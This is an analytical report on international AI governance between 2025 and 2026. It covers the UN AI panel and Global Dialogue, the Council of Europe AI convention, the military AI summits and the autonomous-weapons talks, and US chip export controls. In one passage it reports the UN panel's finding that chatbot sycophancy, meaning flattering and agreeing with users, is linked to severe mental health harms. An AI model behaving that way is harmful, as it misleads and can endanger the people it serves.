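On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI (Axios, 2025). He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations he considered dangerous to progress. He did allow for "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", and offered to help partner countries build their own AI on American technology. At the same meeting, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, welcomed the panel and the Dialogue and supported a central role for the UN.

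The disagreement came to a vote on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States requested a recorded vote, and the appointments passed by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

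The American representative objected to the existence of both the panel and the Dialogue, which her government had let the Assembly create six months earlier. She called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Her objection to the panel "as currently constituted" could be read as a complaint about its membership, but she also objected to the Dialogue, which has no appointed experts.

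Given how soon Kratsios spoke, the administration probably already disliked the project in August and saw no need to fight it, though American policy may instead have hardened during those six months. Adoption without a vote means only that no member asked for one. A government that dislikes a text may let it through because the text does it little harm or because almost no one else would oppose it, and in the records this looks the same as support.

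A recorded vote is better evidence than a consensus because each government has to choose in public. February's vote showed that the United States could not get its closest allies to vote with it, which the August consensus could not have shown. It also showed that the panel could go ahead without American consent.

Even so, the tally is an imperfect measure of support for the UN's role. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one expert, whom Russia had nominated and who, according to Ukraine's representative, helps manage a leading state-owned bank. There were 121 votes and abstentions, and the tally does not show why the other 72 members took no part. Some may have been absent, some may have lost their vote over unpaid dues, and some may have preferred not to choose between Washington and the majority.

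Since the vote, American officials have held the same position on the UN but have been less hostile to cooperation in general. In New Delhi eight days later, Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local". In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had likewise supported work among like-minded countries while opposing frameworks made by international bodies. The administration objects mainly to universal forums, which give Russia and China a part in writing the rules.

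### The panel's first report

The Secretary-General chose the 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel had less than five months between its appointment and the Geneva meeting, and it called its first report preliminary.

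The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety. Its language on severe risks is as strong as any in the Bletchley Declaration. According to UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*, the panel warned that catastrophic harm could come from malicious people misusing AI or from a system acting by itself, and added that the technology is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

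According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control such systems lag behind. The panel documents links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. It also argues that countries are divided by their influence over AI's development as well as their access to it. A country may have many AI users but lack the infrastructure, trained people and public institutions to shape what they use.

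The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. They had little choice, since the resolution already required a non-prescriptive report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar rule. Such a rule lets governments with opposed policies accept the same findings, but it also lets a government welcome the findings and do nothing.

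China, Russia and most American allies voted to appoint a body that then described loss of control and misuse as global dangers. This is the most important fact here for judging whether cooperation is narrowing. The vote doesn't commit these governments to the report's conclusions, because the experts serve in a personal capacity and governments did not approve the report line by line. But the report gives later negotiations a common text that no single government or company wrote.

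The text's usefulness depends on whether governments trust the panel. Two days after the co-chairs presented the preliminary report, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that it "does not establish its independence". Guterres had given the UN's view in Geneva, describing the members as "independent of any government, any company, any institution".

The rules partly support each side. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after appointment. This lets outsiders look for bias but does not remove it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. But the Secretary-General had to give due consideration to governments' nominations, and companies with an interest in the findings may contribute money. Ukraine's complaint about the Russian nominee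 concerned this kind of conflict of interest.

When the Assembly appointed the panel, Britain asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and then to publish those procedures. Publishing them would help more than further assurances, because readers could check whether the panel had followed them.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations says delegations from 163 countries attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the same number and adds that over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 people took part.

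Other sources give different totals. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The UN's figure is the best one for delegations, because the UN ran the meeting. By that count, about 30 of the 193 invited nations did not attend, although Guterres spoke of all 193 taking part together. Attendance was still almost six times the number of states that signed at Bletchley.

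Many countries sent ministers to the Dialogue, but the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science and technology office. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she spoke about the benefits of adopting AI and described voluntary cooperation between government and industry as "the only AI security approach agile enough" to keep up. She hoped that spreading American technology would become an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy". The transcript does not show her repeating the attack on global governance that Kratsios had made in New York and New Delhi. The United States used the Dialogue to present its own approach five months after it had voted against the panel and called the Dialogue an overreach.

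Most other speakers wanted more from the UN. Pakistan's minister said inclusion without investment "is an empty promise", and Zimbabwe's minister backed Guterres's proposal for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power. Senegal spoke for a new network of national centres for capacity-building, whose members include China, Germany, India and Japan. Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work towards a study of a global AI treaty, but negotiations on a treaty are still several steps away.

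Guterres put safety first among four priorities, ahead of human rights, capacity, and transparency about AI's environmental footprint. In the opening session, which the UN published as *Setting the Scene*, he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also proposed a pledge under which companies would test any AI system that children can access, with independent oversight.

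### Capacity or safety first

Before the session, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, researchers and civil society, ranked safety first.

This is a problem for anyone hoping the UN will act on severe risks, because only governments can commit states to anything. It does not mean that governments oppose safety. Most UN members have no company working at the frontier and no institute able to test a frontier model, so for them the lack of capacity is the more immediate problem, and the one that outside money can fix. China has encouraged this order of priorities, and in February it urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Under the resolution, the Dialogue's purpose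 is to support development goals and close digital divides. The ranking is also limited evidence, since it reflects only the views of those who chose to write in.

The same ordering is visible in the co-chairs' summary, written by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

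- AI holds promise for development and innovation, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

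The programme also had four themes, and three of them (opportunities, divides and human rights) clearly match areas in this list. The other theme was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", with a focus on making national approaches compatible. The last area in the list still calls for compatible approaches, but none of the four areas includes the words "safe" or "secure". None mentions frontier systems, common tests or loss of control either, although the Secretary-General had asked for the first two in the opening session and the panel had warned about the third.

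In their read-out report, civil society groups had asked for the summary to adopt a precautionary approach and to call for bans or moratoria on certain uses of AI, including those that meaningfully add to chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The areas of convergence include none of these requests.

The summary's status is a further limit, because the co-chairs wrote it themselves and governments neither negotiated nor signed it. No state has therefore accepted even these general points. The resolution calls for only a co-chairs' summary from the first session, and Tammsaar told delegates that the aim was to understand differences better, not to eliminate them. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that López had spoken before the meeting of producing tangible outcomes. No negotiations took place in Geneva, so none failed,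 but governments had set up a process that could not produce an agreement in its first year.

In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a more ambitious design, a single framework instrument with annexes that governments could negotiate and implement, including a common way to evaluate frontier models. The Geneva session produced nothing of this kind.

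### The 2027 review

The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion in which participants said that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more after Geneva, while the panel has three years. The resolution provides for annual meetings, but it fixes only those of 2026 and 2027 and lets the Assembly decide whether the terms of both bodies continue. The panel's future is therefore also undecided, although its members' appointments run until February 2029. Tanner and colleagues expect the decision, which is part of a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, to coincide with the New York session. But the resolution places the review in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

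For the New York session, unlike the Geneva one, the co-chairs have to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, as input to the review. These understandings would not be binding, but governments would have to negotiate them, so they will be the first real test of whether the UN track can gain depth. Including common baselines for testing frontier models would take the UN beyond the New Delhi Declaration, while repeating the four areas from Geneva would add little except breadth.

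Both new bodies look more likely to survive than to deepen cooperation. The General Assembly can renew them by a vote, and in February 117 states were willing to outvote the United States, so the UN track is sturdier than an arrangement that needs every member's consent. Common understandings are harder to reach because governments have to agree on them.

Funding and leadership are also uncertain. Nextgov reported that President Trump has directed officials to leave several international bodies and cut funding for others. The panel and Dialogue have no dedicated budget to protect them from similar cuts. Guterres, who has pushed hardest for both, leaves office at the end of December 2026.

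Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought that Geneva had given developing countries' governments their first real opportunity to influence AI governance. The invitation-only meetings at Bletchley and Seoul did not offer that opportunity. But participants also doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantive without the United States and China cooperating on specific problems, such as how to respond when a model with published weights causes an incident.

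## Binding treaties and rules for military AI

Governments take on more when they join a treaty than when they sign a summit declaration or vote for a UN panel. To ratify a treaty, a government usually needs its parliament's approval and may have to change its laws, and the other parties can then hold it to its promises. Ratification is therefore a stronger sign of willingness to cooperate than signing a declaration. It is also a late sign, often coming years after the negotiations and sometimes from a different government.

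Since 2023 governments have faced this choice over a human rights treaty drawn up in Europe, and have argued over whether to negotiate a separate treaty on weapons that select their own targets. They have also sought voluntary limits on military AI at a series of summits.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September (Council of Europe, 2024). States outside Europe may join, and the rules cover AI systems from design to decommissioning (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

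Parties must ensure that their public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, and must keep AI from undermining elections and courts. They must assess and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban. When an AI system significantly affects people's rights, those people must be able to get enough information to challenge its use and to complain to an authority. Each party must also oversee compliance at home and report to the other parties within two years of joining.

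The convention has wide exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.

The full convention applies to private companies when they act for a public authority. Otherwise, each government must "address" the risks that their AI creates, either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". For example, if a welfare office uses a language model to rank claims, the office must meet the treaty's full duties, but the company that trained the model has only the duties its own government chooses to impose. The company's tests of an unreleased model, where some of the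 gravest dangers might first appear, would mostly fall outside the convention. The binding treaty therefore contains little about the severe risks that worried governments at Bletchley.

Ten parties signed the Council of Europe convention on the first day, according to Irish Tech News: the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Israel and six smaller European states. At least six more have signed since. A Dutch government list of parties shows that Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the day the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. Albania signed in June 2026.

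The same list shows that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 but gives no date for the treaty taking effect. The convention takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. For the treaty to be in force in early December 2026, the fifth ratification would have had to arrive by the end of August. That is unlikely, because none of the ten other signatories listed from Albania to Liechtenstein had ratified by mid-June.

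Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom appears to have ratified the treaty. The United States signed it in the last months of the Biden administration, and President Trump seems very unlikely to ask the Senate to approve it. The British delay is odder, because the government wants an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law and it signed a binding one two years ago. China took no part in the drafting. It could join only after the treaty takes effect, and only if every party agreed to invite it.

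The EU's ratification is also weaker evidence than ratification usually is. In a declaration attached to the treaty, reproduced in the Dutch entry for the Council of Europe's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, the EU names its AI Act among the laws that will carry out the treaty. The EU had passed that law before it signed, so ratifying required little change. Ratification by a government without such a law would be stronger evidence.

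None of this amounts to a decline. Two years is a normal wait for a treaty of this kind, and new states have kept signing since the US government changed. But the United States is unlikely to join the convention soon, and China is unlikely ever to join.

### Summits on the military use of AI

Like the convention, the new UN panel and Dialogue leave out defence, so governments discuss military AI in separate forums. The results of those forums are an imperfect guide to the prospects for agreement on frontier AI. Armies fear giving up a weapon that their enemies keep, and no government can easily check the software in another country's drones. In civilian AI, the United States and China at least share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. Governments could therefore fail to agree on weapons and still agree on frontier AI. An agreement on weapons would be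 stronger evidence about the prospects for frontier AI than a failure to agree, because it is probably harder to reach.

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit produced a non-binding text. The table combines figures from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, with later counts for the third summit.

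| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

The count of 35 comes from a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), and the count of 45 comes from the Spanish government's undated list of endorsers of REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The Reuters report also implies that China endorsed neither earlier text, while RSIS says it endorsed the first. RSIS is more likely to be right, because Reuters treats the two earlier summits as one and describes only the Seoul text.

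Eighty-five states came to A Coruña, slightly fewer than the 90 or so that went to Seoul, so low attendance does not explain the fall in signatures. Fewer than half of the 85 signed at the close.

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that the United States would annex Greenland, and disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies. In its view, the series also lost momentum when the third summit slipped from late 2025 into 2026. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, gave a different reason, saying that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The text contains 20 principles, including clear chains of command, risk assessments, and sharing information about national oversight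 where security allows. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to bind themselves while their adversaries stay free.

The list of endorsers gives some support to the delegates' explanation. Most EU members are on it, but Poland and the three Baltic states are not. All four border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they may have been reluctant to sign without the United States. They may equally have wanted to avoid limits on weapons they might need soon.

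Afina's explanation fits the American and Chinese decisions better. About two weeks after A Coruña, both governments endorsed the much less demanding New Delhi Declaration, so neither was refusing to sign joint texts in general.

Since 2024, the General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. Some observers blame the Assembly for drawing governments away from the summits, but RSIS calls this misleading because the two countries sponsored the resolutions to take the summits' ideas to more states.

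The A Coruña text also left out three of the five core recommendations that a commission set up through the summit process had made in September 2025. It adopted those on ethical and legal principles and on human responsibility, but omitted a permanent dialogue, a network of experts, and a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS was not surprised by the last omission, since every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risk. Those states include the United States and China, whose presidents had agreed in Lima a year earlier on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

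Nobody has announced a fourth summit. RSIS thinks middle powers could continue the series without the United States and China, but advises them to put the existing principles into practice instead of writing a fourth text.

### Votes on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The General Assembly has voted on such weapons every year since 2023. The figures below are from its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state.

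| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

The United States is the major power that changed sides, supporting the first two resolutions and opposing the next two. On 29 October 2026 it voted no alongside Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). India moved a little the other way. It voted against the 2023 resolution but did not oppose the 2026 one. China abstained in both years.

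The United States changed its position on a mild text. The 2025 UN General Assembly draft praised the "substantial progress" of the existing expert talks and encouraged states to hold further exchanges, but did not set any up. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, was disappointed that it was so modest. The United States had supported stronger language a year earlier, so the new administration's general policy is a likelier cause of the change than the text itself.

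The 2026 resolution went further than the 2025 text, calling on the parties to the main weapons convention to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Seven more states supported it than had supported the 2025 text, whereas more demanding texts at the AI summits lost support. But states risked little by voting for it, because the resolution binds nobody and leaves the negotiations to a forum where any opponent can block them.

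### One objection is enough

That forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to it, each on one kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. Critics say this gives every state a veto and tends to produce the weakest outcome, or none. The parties last adopted a protocol in 2003.

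The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) hold a review conference about every five years. The one in December 2021 ended without progress after the United States, Japan and other countries blocked moves towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021). In November 2023, according to CCW's *Final report* (2025), the parties agreed on a new task for their group of government experts, which was to draft "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

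A month before that decision, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had set a more ambitious target, urging governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Delegates repeated this call at UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The two leaders renewed their appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

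Support for a treaty grew during these years. In September 2025, 42 states said the experts' draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the November 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The last count uses a looser test than the first two, so it may overstate the growth.

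The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair later told diplomats, according to a United Nations transcript. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of its contents. The report's definition of the weapons excludes cases where a person chooses the specific target and the time of attack. The report calls for a responsible human command, limits on the types of target and on the area and length of an operation, and a way to switch the weapon off where feasible. It also warns against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much.

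The ICRC objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war and had not agreed on prohibitions. It wanted bans on weapons that target people and on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support but is not in the final text.

### The November 2026 decision

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Governments arrived with widely differing proposals.

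| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

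The United States argued that states could apply a non-binding document immediately and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, used well, can reduce danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia maintained that existing law covers these weapons and raised procedural objections, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most governments that took part replied that the laws of war were not written for machines that make targeting decisions.

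The conference did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The decision asks the experts to write the instrument by consensus and then recommend whether it should be binding, but it does not use the word "negotiate". The parties could not agree on the conference's agenda or rules of procedure.

Governments have therefore missed the 2026 target. The experts can make a recommendation in 2028 at the earliest, and that also requires consensus. If they recommended a protocol, the parties would still have to adopt it and enough of them would have to ratify it.

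Switzerland, which chaired the conference, nevertheless called the result "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both assessments are fair. Writing a full instrument is progress compared with 2021, when the talks stalled, or 2023, when the experts could only list elements. The United States also had to accept that a binding protocol remains possible, three weeks after it voted against a call for negotiations. But it could join the consensus without changing its position, and it can still block a protocol in 2028. The experts will have twenty days of meetings over two years to resolve the dispute, which has lasted more than a decade.

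Belgium warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside it, through the General Assembly, which can start talks by majority vote. States did this in 2017, when 122 of them adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably have many parties but not the United States, Russia or Israel. 日本時事新聞 sees a particular danger for Japan, which could accept limits that its neighbours did not.

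The case for staying rests on a 1995 protocol in which the CCW parties banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used such lasers. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China. The experts next meet in Geneva on 1 March 2027.

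## Controls on chips and on access to advanced models

Export controls cost a government's own companies revenue and invite retaliation, so they are better evidence than summit declarations of how far one government distrusts another. They are less direct evidence of whether the two could agree on severe risks. The United States restricts chip sales to keep a military and technological lead over China, but it can still want an agreement with China on AI-assisted weapons or loss of control over AI.

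### How the chip controls work

Developers train and run frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence, and for which countries. It also decides how officials treat licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse almost all of them, while under case-by-case review they may approve a sale on conditions. The US government can therefore ease the controls without changing which chips need a licence.

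The rules also apply outside the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but the bureau claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or software.

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, the bureau uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

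The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Most chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length keeps their scores comparable. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. A second test covers weaker chips with high performance for their area, since a buyer could combine many of them.

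The table applies the formula to the speeds Nvidia publishes for 16-bit operations.

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 8 |

Nvidia also advertises a speed of 1,979 for the H100, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. The rule does not count the speed gained this way.

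Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule and fitted it closely to the limits. Its TPP is about half the main threshold. Its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is about 2.9. The density limit is 3.2 for chips with a TPP below 2,400 and 1.6 for chips at or above that level. The H20 avoided the controls because its TPP is 32 points below 2,400.

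The H200's TPP is 3.3 times the threshold and 6.7 times that of the H20. It calculates as fast as the H100, which the United States had blocked from China since 2022, and moves data to and from memory about 40% faster. The US decision to license the H200 for China matters most for training new models, which depends heavily on calculating speed. Running a finished model often depends more on memory speed, which TPP doesn't measure. The H200 is only a fifth better than the H20 in memory speed, so the difference in TPP overstates the US concession for that use.

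The US government withheld the B200 and the rest of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The January 2026 rule that made H200 licences possible covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, and the B200 exceeds both limits.

### Four years of changes

The main changes to the controls up to December 2026 show steady tightening only for the first two and a half years, although many accounts describe the tightening as steady throughout.

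| Date | American measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | A revised test based on TPP, and licences for more countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory and more equipment; 140 organisations added to a trade blacklist | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework: licensing of chips worldwide and of some model weights | Tighter |
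| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, which stops its sale | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Framework | Looser |
| July 2025 | Promise of licences for the H20 | Looser |
| September 2025 | Affiliates rule: blacklist extended to companies that listed ones own by half or more | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule paused for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser |
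| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Much of the tightening in this period was an effort to make the original policy work, as the first two rules show. The bureau's 2022 rule controlled chips that both had a performance score of at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then made versions for China that calculated just as fast but had slower connections. The 2023 rule dropped the connection test, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new rule.

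The Biden administration took a larger step a week before it left office, when it issued the AI Diffusion Framework. The framework sorted the world into tiers, with close allies in the first and limits on most other countries. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, a commentary in AI Frontiers (2026), notes that it put western Europe in the first tier and much of eastern Europe in the second. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, after industry and allied governments protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

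US policy on selling the H20 to China reversed within about three months. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the chip there, and in July that the government had promised to grant one. In August it agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200 and that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The January rule then set conditions on security and on supply for American buyers.

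Of the seven changes in the table since April 2025, four loosened the controls and three tightened them. The changes differ in importance, so the tally shows only that policy has moved both ways. A better measure is the performance of the chips China can legally buy. In 2024 it could buy the H20, which had 15% of the H100's processing performance. At the end of 2026 it can buy the H200, which has 44% of the B200's, though the share would be smaller against Nvidia's newest chips. By this measure, China's legal access has improved.

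Morrison Foerster's lawyers nevertheless see a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". They are right about scope, since the rules started with chips and equipment and have expanded since 2022 to cover memory, contract manufacturers and remote access to computing. But the limit on what China may buy directly has meanwhile become less strict.

Washington has also become more willing to bargain over its chip controls. The Biden administration insisted that they protected national security and were not negotiable. The Trump administration has taken a share of the revenue from chip sales and paused a rule as part of a trade deal. This makes an agreement that includes chips more conceivable, but it also gives Beijing reason to doubt that any concession will last.

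### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that were barred from buying Blackwell chips could often rent access to them. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could lawfully import the chips and let a Chinese company use them over the internet. The new rule is meant to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

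An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200 chips, and facilities that share work over a network count as one. Frontier developers use clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so the rule leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing power for ordinary business but far too little to train a frontier model.

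The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The same document eases other controls by formally repealing most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including its control on model weights.

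Smuggling is a second reason for the rule. *No Red Flags*, an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is around a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

Part of their evidence is public. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times more than Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap consists mostly of servers that travelled through other countries. Shipping ordinary servers this way is legal, but Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests AI hardware. The inference is reasonable,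 but the total of 1.5 gigawatts also relies on private data that outsiders can't check.

If the estimate is roughly right, the controls have held China back less than the rules suggest. The estimate is also discouraging for anyone who hopes for a treaty limiting computing power, because the United States appears to have lost track of a very large number of chips even with the law, the manufacturer and most of the supply chain on its side.

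### China's measures

China began to retaliate by restricting mineral exports, where it has the stronger position. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. The day after the American rule of December 2024, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025 it responded to tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths.

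China took its largest step after the United States published the affiliates rule on 30 September 2025. On 9 October, China announced controls on more rare earths and, following the American practice of applying such rules to foreign-made products, included some goods made in other countries with small amounts of Chinese material. It also said it would review rare earth sales case by case when they were for advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses.

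Three weeks later the two presidents reached a truce in South Korea. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*, China agreed to suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States paused the affiliates rule for a year and lowered some tariffs. The fact sheet describes the general licences as the "de facto removal" of every such control China had imposed since 2023, which is an American interpretation. China suspended the October controls only until 10 November 2026 and kept the licensing system it set up in April.

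The bureau extended the American pause from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Washington would have had little reason to do this if it expected China to bring back its October controls, so the extension is indirect evidence that the truce was holding. But a two-month extension is a much weaker commitment than the original one-year pause.

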